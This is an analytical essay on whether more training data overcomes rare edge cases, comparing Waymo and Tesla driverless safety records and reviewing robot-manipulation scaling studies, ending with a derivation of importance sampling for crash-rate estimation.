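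Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. These figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent because of chance alone.

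The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not meet RAND's test, because the rule of three requires a record without deaths, regardless of blame. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports one death among Waymo's collisions between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle, whose driver fled. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. The national death rate also includes rural roads and motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

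Waymo's figures depend on its estimate of how often people crash. It takes police reports from the areas it serves and raises the number of injury crashes by 32 per cent to allow for unreported ones. If that correction is too large, the estimate makes people look more dangerous than they are, but even without it Waymo would have about 77 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Empty cars also distort the comparison, because a crash is less likely to injure someone when one of the cars has nobody in it. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California.

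The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison that avoids the second problem by counting all crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars crashed 1.28 times per million miles, 68 per cent less often than human drivers, who crashed 4.06 times. The data ended in 2024, so it covers older software and a much smaller service.

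Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports two further objections. Some critics argue that the comparison sets new cars with expensive sensors against an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it may mostly show the value of automatic braking. That weakens the claim that Waymo's software is better than an attentive driver in a modern car, but not the claim that it has fewer crashes than the traffic around it. Koopman objects that overall safety figures can hide edge cases and minor incidents. He is right that a fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious weakness in some rare situation, and several such weaknesses have appeared in Waymo's fleet.

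### Rare failures that a large fleet found

A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter will encounter a situation that arises once every 10 million miles about five times a quarter, but one that arises once every billion miles only once every five years on average. Driving at this scale therefore reveals, in traffic, weaknesses that no test programme could have found, but not those that appear only in the rarest situations.

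School buses are the best-known case. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses, many of them in Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. Regulators have been investigating whether the update worked.

Stopped school buses are common, which makes this failure more worrying than the one with the backwards pickup. The car has to judge from the lights and stop arm whether to pass or wait, because the bus otherwise looks the same. Some human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, and software that learns from recorded traffic could learn to do the same. More recordings of ordinary traffic would not correct that. A developer would need to find the relevant clips and label the correct response, or write the rule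 into the system.

Waymo discovered another weakness as it extended its service to freeways. In May 2026, it paused freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities because its cars had trouble with construction zones. According to federal data cited in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix*, no Waymo car in Phoenix had been in a crash related to freeway construction, so the company paused trips there before the problem caused a crash. The failures on flooded roads and around school buses show that a car can have a much lower crash rate than people and still make mistakes that an ordinary driver could easily avoid.

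### Tesla and the 10 billion miles

The figure of roughly 10 billion miles that Musk gave in January 2026 refers to training. Tesla's cars had passed it by May, almost all of it with customers behind the wheel who were supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. The unseen-mass law gives no reason to treat 10 billion miles as the point at which driving becomes safe.

Tesla began running driverless cars in Austin in January, before reaching the milestone, and by April it had about 25 of them in Texas, according to Understanding Robots. On an earnings call in July, the company claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles, and on 3 September it claimed more than a million. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) lists unsupervised service in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, while cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried safety monitors, as California's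 rules required.

The expansion after May is consistent with Musk's forecast, but it may have other causes. Tesla introduced the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, and was able to expand in Texas and Florida because those states place few restrictions on driverless cars. The company also had a commercial reason to expand quickly, since Musk's pay package includes a target of one million robotaxis.

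On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised trips or testing before the paid service began. If the unsupervised total had kept growing at its rate from late July to early September, it would have reached about 7.6 million miles by the announcement. Most of the 10 million miles could therefore have been driverless, but Tesla had also run supervised robotaxis since June 2025, and nobody outside the company can determine the split without a breakdown.

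Tesla's crash record is even harder to judge. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim by Tesla's head of AI that its robotaxis had driven that distance without a notable incident. Even if "notable" covers every injury, a driver who crashed at the human rate in Waymo's comparison would have about a 24 per cent chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The record is therefore too short to distinguish Tesla's software from an average driver. Companies have to report crashes to the federal regulator, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of driverless miles. James notes that Tesla had released neither detailed safety data nor a breakdown of those miles by city.

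Ten million driverless miles would be enough for a useful comparison of injuries, but not of deaths. Over that distance, we would expect about 38 injury crashes at the human rate and about 7 at Waymo's, a difference much too large to put down to chance. We would expect only about 0.1 deaths at the national rate. In 2016, when no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles, Paddock said that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety (quoted in Fortune, 2016). She was right about deaths, but too pessimistic about injuries if a system is several times safer or more dangerous than people.

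### What the comparison between Waymo and Tesla supports

Tesla's 10 billion miles are about 37 times Waymo's 271 million, yet Waymo has by far the larger driverless record. The companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that data matters little or that cars cannot drive themselves with cameras alone.

Even if everything else were equal, 37 times as much data would bring only a moderate advantage. Under the unseen-mass law, it would cut the share of unfamiliar situations to about a sixth if the Zipf exponent is 2, but only to about half if the exponent is 1.25. Better sensors, or a decision to stay off some roads, could easily make up for that difference. The ratio is also a poor measure of training data. Waymo's scaling study used 5.6 million miles of human driving and no driverless miles, while Tesla's total counts all miles driven, including uneventful stretches that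 would not all be used for training.

One advantage of supervised miles is that when a customer takes over from the software, the recording shows a situation the software got into and how a person responded, much like the corrections that DAgger collects. Tesla's fleet can gather these recordings on almost any road where its customers drive. But they can't show whether the software would have recovered without the takeover. Understanding Robots makes the related point that it is easier for a car to drive smoothly and confidently with a safety driver present.

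Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes cars that combine cameras with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and radar, which works in heavy rain and fog. The cars also carry detailed maps, so the computer can focus on what has changed, such as a temporary stop sign. A separate program checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. Waymo says no company can find every edge case on the road, and it simulates tens of billions of miles to look for more.

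Each of these reduces what the driving model must learn from examples. If lidar detects something solid in the lane, the car can stop without identifying it. If the map shows where a lane ends, the model does not have to infer it from worn paint in the dark. Waymo's record is therefore good evidence for the whole system, including the staff who can advise its cars remotely, but weaker evidence about how far training data alone can go. The record also cannot establish Waymo's claim that the additional sensors are indispensable, since the company has no comparable driverless fleet that uses only cameras.

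Tesla's case rests on breadth and cost. Its customers drive wherever they choose, so its software encounters more of the long tail than a service in a few cities would. A car that needs only cameras is also cheaper to build in large numbers. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to reach its first 10 million autonomous miles, whereas Tesla's robotaxis took about a year and a half. The comparison favors Tesla because it started later, with mature computing and years of customers' driving to draw on, and because its total may include supervised miles. Even so, if Tesla's cars turn out to be about as safe as Waymo's in the same cities, it will be hard to argue that cameras and a large amount of data cannot be enough.

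Understanding Robots, written by a self-described Tesla sceptic, regards Tesla's decision to add driverless cars as a credible sign that the company believes they are safe, but withholds a conclusion until crash data exists. The writer's rides with Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, were almost flawless. They cannot substitute for crash data, because human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, and hundreds more rides would be almost flawless too.

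The comparison shows only that raw mileage is a bad predictor of when a company will be ready to run a driverless service. Tesla's ten billion supervised miles did not by themselves produce a service on the scale of Waymo's, which was built with far fewer miles. Tesla's data may still prove useful later, or Waymo might encounter fewer unexpected problems if it had as much.

### Whether driving skill transfers to new cities

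If each city had its own long tail of rare situations, a company would have to collect data from scratch every time it expanded. Each launch should need less local data than the one before if most of what a car learns in Phoenix also holds in Atlanta. The limiting argument's third premise, that data needs grow faster than supply as scope widens, is much stronger if little carries over between cities.

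By September 2026, Waymo had more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities, according to Clubic, and it plans to reach Madrid in 2027. Before the cars drive themselves, people drive them to map the streets, and specialists then test the onboard software, according to El Español. Waymo says the maps let it offer fully driverless service from a customer's first trip, though by then the cars have already made trips with human drivers.

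This preparation combines the transfer of existing driving skill with new data collection. A map of lanes and traffic lights provides local information, not a new driving skill, but test drives can reveal local habits and road layouts that engineers then add to the training data. To separate the two effects, outsiders would need Waymo to publish how well its software drives in a new city before any training on local data, and how much local data it adds before each launch.

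Some evidence suggests that what a driving system learns in one place transfers to others. Naumann and colleagues trained and tested on completely separate regions, and error on the unfamiliar roads fell as they added data from elsewhere, at least in open-loop tests. Waymo's crash rates also suggest transfer. In Phoenix, where Waymo has driven the most, its cars had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles up to the end of 2025. Its average for all five areas up to June 2026 was only slightly higher, at 0.67, although the human rate was almost twice as high across the five as in Phoenix. The software therefore seems to have handled more dangerous streets without a matching rise in crashes.

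Average crash rates can hide differences between cities. The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Austin was a new market for Waymo at the end of the study period, so the figure probably rests on few miles and may be due to chance, but an early lack of local experience could produce the same result. Waymo's safety comparison covers only five areas and leaves out its newest cities.

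Tesla's expansion beyond Austin is not a clean test either. Tesla brought unsupervised service to five more cities in about eight months, whereas Waymo spent years in its first markets. But Tesla's customers had been driving in all five cities beforehand, so the company may already have had plenty of local data. All six cities, including Austin, are in Texas and Florida, where a car can learn little about driving on snow.

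## What more data has achieved in robot manipulation

Driving companies can record people who would have been driving anyway. Robot developers have no equivalent, because people pick up cups and fold towels without leaving a record of how their hands moved or how hard they gripped. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) contrasts this with language models, whose developers could use books, code and webpages that people had written for other purposes. To get a record of what a robot saw, what it did and what happened next, somebody has to run a robot or a simulator.

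### Where robot data comes from

Researchers usually collect robot data by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot's arms through a task while a computer records the camera images and the movements. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher et al., 2026) reports that the DROID project needed 50 people and 12 months to gather 350 hours of data this way. Because the operators try to do the task well, the data contains fewer slips and recoveries than one would expect from the number of hours.

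The roboticist Ken Goldberg has put the gap between robot data and text at 100,000 years, roughly how long a person would take to read everything used to train a large language model. That is nearly 900 million hours. One of the largest robot datasets that a company has claimed contains half a million hours, or 57 years. But the comparison treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of manipulation, and nobody has shown that the two are equally informative. Developers also don't have to close the whole gap with robot data, since they can start from models already trained on text and images.

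Another way to narrow the gap is to record people instead of robots. In EgoMimic, one of the projects that Amirian and colleagues review, people recorded about 1,400 demonstrations an hour with their own hands, compared with 135 using the robot. A robot trained on two hours of robot data and one hour of human data scored 128 points, while one trained on three hours of robot data scored 74.

Brooks doubts that robots will become dexterous by learning from videos of hands, because people handle things by feeling pressure and slip, and a camera records neither. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) partly answer him in *Ego4WAM*. They trained a world model on 15,000 hours of first-person video with no record of force and no labels for the hands' movements, then trained it further on robot demonstrations. On the precision tasks in RoboDojo, a benchmark run in simulation, success rose from 1.25 to 16.25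 per cent. It reached 22.25 per cent when the part of the model that chooses actions could also use the predicted video. The model evidently learned something about precise handling from images alone, but it still failed in more than three-quarters of attempts.

Other results look more like what Brooks would predict. In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of a two-armed robot's controller on putting a tool into a pegboard holder. Each version made 25 attempts, and all 125 failed. Carrying the tool to the board was worth 75 per cent of the score, and inserting it was worth the rest. One version averaged 72 per cent, so it nearly always reached the board and then failed at the step that depends most on contact. The controller received camera images and joint positions but no force measurements. However, the images were only 224 pixels across, and low resolution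 could have caused the same failures.

### Rooms, objects and demonstrations

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurement of how robot skill grows with data. The team collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper carried from room to room, and ran a real robot more than 15,000 times. The two tasks they studied in detail were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat.

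For each task, they recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each place. They then trained separate controllers on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these places and tested them in eight new places with new objects. They gave the robot up to three points for each step of a task and converted the points into a score between 0 and 1. The gap between this score and a perfect 1 shrank approximately as a power of the number of training places and objects.

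Extra demonstrations in the same places stopped helping after about 50 per place. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 places, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32. Extra objects in the same room had a similar limit. According to Amirian and colleagues, who read the figures off the published chart, the score for pouring water rose from 0.14 with one room to 0.74 with sixteen. When four bottles were recorded in each of the sixteen rooms instead of one, the score was 0.73.

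Demonstrations recorded in the same kitchen are correlated, so for estimating how a robot will perform somewhere new, 1,600 demonstrations from 32 rooms are closer to 32 independent samples than to 1,600.

Lin and colleagues used the result to plan data collection for two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people spent one afternoon recording 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. The resulting controllers succeeded 87.5 and 90 per cent of the time in new places with new objects. So the number of rooms and objects a robot must see to learn a single household skill can be small.

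The number is small partly because the controller used DINOv2, a vision network that others had already trained on a very large collection of images. Robot training then adjusted all of the network's weights. With this network, the controller scored 0.90 on pouring water. It scored 0.03 with a network of the same size trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, and 0.66 with a smaller version of DINOv2.

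Ninety per cent is also far from reliable, and the law predicts that the last few percentage points would take much more data. Lin and colleagues extrapolated that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task alone would take 1,191 pairs of places and objects, about 37 times the 32 pairs they had used to reach 0.93. They did not test the prediction, and with six data points per curve they could not tell whether the shortfall would keep shrinking or level off above zero.

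### Whether the curve levels off

*Choose What to Manipulate* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, early 2026) appears to reach a different conclusion. A robot had to do tasks in cluttered scenes, such as fetching a particular drink from a shelf. A separate detector draws a box around the target in the camera image, and the controller learns to handle whatever is in the box. The researchers trained 76 controllers, each on 1 to 16 kinds of object, and tested each one 480 times on objects it had not seen.

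They fitted four types of curve to the results. An exponential curve and a curve that levels off at a floor fitted best on both tasks. The power law also fitted closely, explaining 94 per cent of the variation on one task and 99 per cent on the other. They concluded that performance saturates, whereas the power law of Lin and colleagues implies growth without limit.

That contrast is mistaken because the earlier law describes the shortfall from a perfect score, which can keep shrinking without the score ever passing 100 per cent. The important question is whether the shortfall approaches zero or levels off above it. Wu and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.76 to the rubbish-sorting task. If that law holds, going from 16 kinds of object to 64 would cut the shortfall to about a third, whereas a curve that had nearly levelled off would show hardly any gain. They stopped at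 16, so each curve rests on five dataset sizes, too few to choose between the two predictions.

Their scoring alone could create a floor. Part of the score depends on speed, so a robot that completes every task correctly but slowly never gets full marks, and training on more kinds of object might not make it faster.

Another of their experiments is more useful for understanding the long tail. They trained 20 controllers on different sets of eight objects, using the same amount of data each time, and performance varied considerably. Controllers trained on a good mix of shapes were much better at throwing away rubbish, which varies a lot in shape. The choice of set mattered much less for fetching drinks, which are mostly similar in shape. The number of objects in a training set therefore doesn't show how many different things a controller can learn from it.

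### More hours or more tasks

These experiments hold the task fixed, but a household robot has to learn many tasks. A developer with a limited budget must choose between recording common tasks more thoroughly and adding rarer ones. Sun and colleagues tested both options by pretraining a robot model on labelled first-person videos of people working, before its final training on the benchmark.

They began with 1,000 hours of data covering the 500 most common tasks. In one series, they kept those tasks and increased the total to 4,000 hours. In the other, they added progressively rarer tasks until they had 6,000, keeping about two hours per task, for a total of 12,000 hours. On RoboDojo's generalization tasks, the first series raised the score from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 100, and the second raised it from 5.0 to 7.0. Both raised the score on long tasks from 12.0 to 16.2. Precision declined as rarer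 tasks were added. The second series therefore achieved no more than the first, which covered only common tasks but did so thoroughly, despite using three times as many hours and twelve times as many tasks.

Sun and colleagues recommend covering common behaviour well before expanding into the tail, but their experimental design favours that conclusion. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the average task in the largest set received a twelfth as much training as a task in the smallest. Some of the decline in precision may come from too little training on each task and might disappear with a longer run. The benchmark also doesn't measure most of the rare skills, so a model that had learned one of the 5,500 additional tasks would score higher only if the test included something similar.

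Choghari and colleagues tested the effect of removing rare categories of task from the training data. Their FineART dataset contains 1,718 hours of teleoperated two-armed work on 151 tasks. Two common categories, which cover picking up, placing and sorting things, take up about 77 per cent of the time. The rest involves handling cloth, using tools, routing cables, aligning parts and inserting them. They trained one controller on everything and another, for the same number of steps, on only the two common categories, which left 106 tasks and 71 per cent of the usable data. The average success rate was 24.7 per cent for the first controller and 14.0 per cent for the second.

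| Task (25 attempts each) | Success with all the data | Success without the rarer categories |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a shelf | 64% | 68% |
| Fold a towel | 44% | 0% |
| Put a flower in a vase | 16% | 8% |
| Put a tool in a pegboard holder | 0% | 0% |
| Put a cup on a saucer | 12% | 0% |
| Sort tools | 12% | 8% |
| Average | 24.7% | 14.0% |

Choghari and colleagues conclude that variety in the tail drives generalization, reasoning that the categories they kept nominally cover the test tasks. Towel folding fits that argument poorly, because cloth handling was one of the categories they removed, and towel folding accounts for about two thirds of the fall in success. On the other tasks, the controllers succeeded 26 and 21 times out of 125, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment clearly shows that a robot that never practises with cloth can't fold a towel, but it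 gives only weak evidence that practice with cloth, cables and tools helps a robot put a cup on a saucer.

The two studies use "rare" for different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about the value of rare tasks. The tasks missing from the smaller FineART set averaged about 11 hours of robot data each, while each task in *Ego4WAM* had two hours of human video. Folding towels is also common in daily life and rare only in the FineART data. A developer will probably benefit from adding a few dozen well-recorded skills that customers want, but adding thousands of skills with little data for each may not help if training isn't also lengthened.

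### What else varies between datasets

Amirian and colleagues work for Hub Labs, which built HubEgo-100K for variety and so has an interest in showing that variety matters. Their review still includes results on both sides.

The clearest evidence that the variety of training data matters, and not only the amount, comes from RT-1, an early robot model from Google. Removing a quarter of its tasks, which made up only 3 per cent of the data, hurt generalization as much as removing 49 per cent of the data. In the DROID project, a controller trained on fewer scenes did worse in unfamiliar conditions than one trained on the same amount of data from more scenes. However, a 2026 study by Long and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed at 200,000 video clips and found no consistent gain from increasing the variety of scenes, objects or interactions alone.

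Long and colleagues found a small benefit from selecting usable footage. Adding 3,976 hours of raw first-person video to the training data made a robot model slightly worse than one trained on robot data alone. Adding only the 975 hours with a steady camera and a visible hand made it slightly better. Both differences were only a point or two.

Variety among the people who demonstrate a task can reduce a robot's performance. In another study in the review, 300 demonstrations from six operators of mixed ability produced a worse controller than 200 from one experienced operator. New kitchens and new operators both make a dataset more "diverse", but a new kitchen adds a situation that the robot may meet later, whereas a clumsy operator adds an inferior way of handling a situation already in the data.

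More detailed labels can also improve a controller without adding hours of recordings. People labelled every step in the FineART recordings, about 13 per episode, with a phrase specifying which object to move and where. Choghari and colleagues tested two controllers on putting a toy donut in the left, middle or right bin, as instructed. The one trained with the step labels succeeded in all 25 trials. The one trained on the same recordings without the labels succeeded in 8 and put the donut in the wrong bin in the other 17.

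More data on a few tasks can even reduce a model's ability on other tasks. The same team took a model prepared on another dataset, ABC, and trained it further on five tasks with a new robot. They then tested it on putting a cable in a bin, although the further training had included no cables. The success rate was 52 per cent with 10 demonstrations of each of the five tasks, 4 per cent with 50, and 20 per cent with 250. For the model prepared on FineART, the rate rose from 36 to 60 per cent. Each figure is based on 25 attempts, so the details are uncertain, but the ABC model apparently lost some of its broader skill as it specialised.

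HubEgo-100K gives a rough idea of how quickly new objects become rare as a varied collection grows. Its first release contains 10,124 hours from 12,227 people in about 15,500 places, from building sites to watchmakers' benches. When the team took the recordings in random order, the last tenth of the hours added about 84 new nouns to a vocabulary of 3,709 that a model had used to describe them. New objects were still appearing, but slowly. The noun count understates how much was new, because "cup" covers every cup and the descriptions average only seven words.

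### Claims from the largest datasets

Companies have collected far more data than any of these experiments used. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 37,000 hours of data from 16 types of robot, and mentions rivals with about 60,000 hours (LingBot-VLA 2.0) and over 100,000 (Xiaomi-Robotics-1). Generalist, a robotics company, claims 270,000 hours for its GEN-0 model and more than 500,000 for GEN-1. The company says GEN-1 succeeds up to 99 per cent of the time on selected tasks after about an hour of robot data.

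Ye and colleagues report that more data consistently lowered their model's prediction error on recordings held back from training and made difficult behaviour on real robots more reliable. The lower error is weak evidence for the greater reliability, because Lin and colleagues found that this kind of error often failed to match how well a robot performed. Driving researchers have the same problem with open-loop tests.

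Published experiments make it plausible that broad pretraining reduces the robot data needed for each new task, which is part of Generalist's claim. A model pretrained on FineART and given 25 demonstrations per task on a new robot succeeded 26.4 per cent of the time. Without that pretraining, it succeeded 18.4 per cent of the time with 250 demonstrations per task. Sun and colleagues found that 20 robot demonstrations of folding a cloth were not enough, even with 500 human demonstrations of the same task. When the model had first trained on thousands of other tasks, the same 20 robot demonstrations were enough for 80 per cent success in familiar conditions, though this result, like the FineART one, is well below 99 per cent.

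A shared benchmark would be a better check, but the RoboDojo results that Sun and colleagues present include no GEN model. The table gives success rates for some of the models in those results. The Ego4WAM figures come from the team's own tests, and the others come from the benchmark's official leaderboard.

| Model | Hours of robot and human data | Generalization tasks | Precision tasks | All tasks |
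|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Not given | 8.2% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| OpenWAM-α | 6,300 | 14.8% | 9.3% | 11.9% |
| Xiaomi-1 | 107,200 | 17.0% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Ego4WAM | 15,100 | 12.2% | 22.3% | 14.4% |
| GalaxeaVLA-0.5 | Not given | 12.8% | 20.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 30.5% | 4.0% | 22.5% |

Total hours of data do not predict the models' ranking well. Xiaomi's model had about seven times as much data as Ego4WAM and did about equally well overall, although it did better on the generalization tasks. The models also differ in design, so the comparison does not show that the additional hours were useless.

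GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, has the highest average. It was far ahead on tasks that require a robot to generalise, remember or follow open-ended instructions, but it succeeded on only 4 per cent of the precision tasks. This fits the idea that a robot can learn much about what to do from text and images but needs physical data to learn careful movement. Some of the long tail in housework, such as working out what an unusual request means, may therefore need no robot data.

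### Tests in unseen homes

A robot that succeeds in the laboratory can fail after small changes. Sun and colleagues trained a real robot on 300 demonstrations of putting objects into a basket. It succeeded 60 per cent of the time in familiar conditions, 10 per cent with new objects and never in changed surroundings, such as with a different tablecloth or lighting. Adding 100 human demonstrations with the new objects raised its success with them to 60 per cent, but adding 100 in the new surroundings raised its success there to only 20 per cent.

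The most direct evidence about homes comes from tests of π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. According to Amirian and colleagues, its developers varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 but kept the number of distinct samples the same. Performance in homes the robot had never entered generally improved with more locations, and with 104 it came close to that of a model trained in the test homes.

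For the chores Physical Intelligence tested, most of what a robot must learn to work in a new home seems to carry over from other homes. DexWild, another project in the review, provides similar evidence. Its robot succeeded 68.5 per cent of the time in unfamiliar places after training that included human demonstrations from 93 environments, nearly four times the rate with robot data alone.

But a robot can do nearly as well in a new home as in a familiar one and still do badly in both. The comparison measures how much performance drops when the home changes, not how many chores the robot is unable to do in any home. On RoboDojo, the same π0.5 succeeded at only 7 per cent of tasks. RoboDojo's designers chose tasks that would separate good models from bad ones, whereas π0.5's developers picked household chores to show what it could do. The homes, tasks and scoring also differ between π0.5,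 DexWild and the single-task controllers of Lin and colleagues, so their results cannot be used to rank the three systems.

### What 99 per cent on a chosen task leaves unmeasured

A success rate of 99 per cent takes many trials to establish. By the rule of three, a robot would have to succeed 300 times in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. Robot studies rarely test a task that often. At the same confidence level, the donut result of 25 successes in 25 trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as 89 per cent.

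The 99 per cent figure also applies only to the conditions of the test. If a company collects an hour of data on one workbench and tests the robot there, the figure describes the robot's performance at that workbench. Performance can fall when conditions change. Nie and colleagues' own system, in which a language model directs a robot through tools such as grasp planners, succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks. On LIBERO-Plus, which disturbs those tasks in seven ways, it succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time, so it failed about 76 times as often on much the same tasks.

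A success rate does not distinguish a badly folded towel from a dropped pan of hot oil. Companies can usually measure the first kind of failure within a day, but the second may be too dangerous to cause on purpose.

The choice of tasks matters most for the long tail. Developers can easily collect an hour of robot data for any chore they can name in advance, and 1,000 such chores would take 1,000 hours, less than FineART contains. This could make robots very useful in factories and warehouses, where managers can list the work and keep the surroundings stable. In a home, some tasks are unforeseen, such as dealing with a jammed drawer or a bag that splits on the way to the bin. Developers won't have collected an hour of data for those tasks, and the 99 per cent figure does not include them.

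## Adding rare cases to the training data

Developers can train more on rare events without waiting for more of them to happen. They can search existing recordings for rare events, give rare clips more influence in training, stage rare events in a traffic simulator, or generate new footage with a world model.

| Method | Input | Output | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Existing recordings | Real clips of rare events | Misses events that nobody recorded or that the search software cannot recognise |
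| Oversampling or reweighting | Rare clips already found | The same clips with more influence on the model | Adds no new information and can worsen ordinary performance |
| Simulating | A model of normal traffic and a way to make it more dangerous | Dangerous encounters, with crash-rate estimates | Results apply to the simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic |
| Generating | Real clips, descriptions and reference images | New camera or lidar footage | Invented details can be wrong, and somebody has to specify the event |

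### Searching recordings

A fleet records far more than its engineers can watch, so software has to pick out the useful clips. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe doing this for a driving world model developed by the Chinese company Meituan and two research institutions. They ran object detectors over driving logs, kept clips with dense or varied traffic, bad weather or high speeds, and balanced the groups so that simple scenes would not dominate. A targeted search can produce results quickly, as it did for difficult merges in the Li Auto study.

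Even a very large archive may contain almost no footage of a particular event. Cheng and colleagues looked for trucks carrying large trees and found fewer than five clips in hundreds of thousands of hours of footage. Search software can also miss events that the fleet did record. From behind, the branches hide nearly all of the truck, and a detector trained on 50,000 real clips found only 1 per cent of the labelled examples in a test. A search for large vehicles using this detector would probably have missed most of the trucks.

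In *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) searched for rare and hard cases without using a list of event types. They took about 500 hours of video filmed by people walking through 30 cities, reconstructed each walker's path from the images and trained a model to plan the next five seconds of walking. They then scored 287,820 further episodes in two ways. The first score measured how unusual each episode was in its combination of objects, their positions and the walker's movement, and the top 5 per cent counted as rare. The second measured how far the model's planned path was from the walker's actual path, and the worst 4.92 per cent counted as hard.

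The two searches found mostly different episodes. Xia and colleagues report that 24 per cent of the hard episodes were rare and 14 per cent of the rare ones were hard. The two sets were nearly the same size, so these percentages should be nearly equal, and at least one of them must be wrong. Either figure still implies that most of the model's worst mistakes happened in fairly common situations, which a search for unusual scenes would not have found.

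Searching for mistakes requires a correct answer to compare with. In this study the reference path was itself an estimate from video, so some of the hard episodes may reflect reconstruction errors. The team had also removed clips with stairs, lifts or doorways because they were outside the task, so neither search could reveal problems there.

### Giving rare clips more weight

Once engineers have found rare clips, they can show them to the model more often or increase each clip's effect on the model's weights. If one clip in 100,000 shows an event and the engineers want it to make up 1 per cent of training, the model has to see each clip of the event about 1,000 times as often as before. The model is then less likely to lose what it has learned about the event. But repetition adds no new examples of the event, so the model may memorise the particular street and vehicle in a clip instead of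 learning what to do.

Concentrating on difficult cases can also harm performance on ordinary ones. Xia and colleagues continued training their model on different sets of extra clips and measured the average distance between its planned path and the walker's.

| Extra training clips | Error on all test episodes | Error on hard test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.094 m | 0.286 m |
| Random | 0.091 m | 0.277 m |
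| Hard | 0.121 m | 0.230 m |
| Hard and random | 0.093 m | 0.217 m |

Training on hard clips alone reduced the error on hard episodes by 20 per cent but raised the overall error by 29 per cent. Mixing in random clips returned the overall error to about its original level and further reduced the error on hard episodes. The test is open-loop, so it does not show whether a robot would have had fewer collisions.

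Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test facility, describes a similar difficulty, which he calls the seesaw problem, in Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*. Engineers find a problem and train on simulated variations of it, but later another side of the same problem appears, or a new one does.

Oversampling also distorts the frequencies a model learns. If one in a million pedestrians at a certain kind of kerb steps out without looking, but one in a hundred training clips shows this happening, a prediction model will overestimate the risk by a factor of about 10,000. Engineers can correct this by weighting each clip's training error by the ratio of its real frequency to its frequency in the training set. They may choose not to if they want the car to be more cautious than the real frequencies would make it.

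### Importance sampling

The same correction allows engineers to estimate how often a car would crash in ordinary traffic from tests full of staged dangers. Statisticians call it importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability of a drive x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, where dangerous drives are more common. After n test drives, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

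where f(x) is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the weight of the drive. If a dangerous event has a probability of one in a million in real traffic and the engineers sample it once in a hundred drives, its weight is 0.000001/0.01, or 0.0001. In 10,000 test drives it occurs about 100 times. If it always causes a crash, the weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 drives gives one in a million, the real rate.

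The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average if the engineers repeated the whole test many times. Drives that come up too often count for correspondingly less, so q cancels out of the expected value:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,f(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}=\sum_x P(x)\,f(x)$$

This requires q(x) to be above zero for every crash that can happen in reality. A crash that the test can never produce is left out of the sum on the left, so the estimate will be too low no matter how many drives the engineers run.

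In the example, importance sampling needs about 10,000 times fewer drives than ordinary sampling to reach the same precision. A bad choice of q, however, can make it far worse than ordinary sampling. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x f(x)\,\frac{P(x)^2}{q(x)}-\mu^2\right)$$

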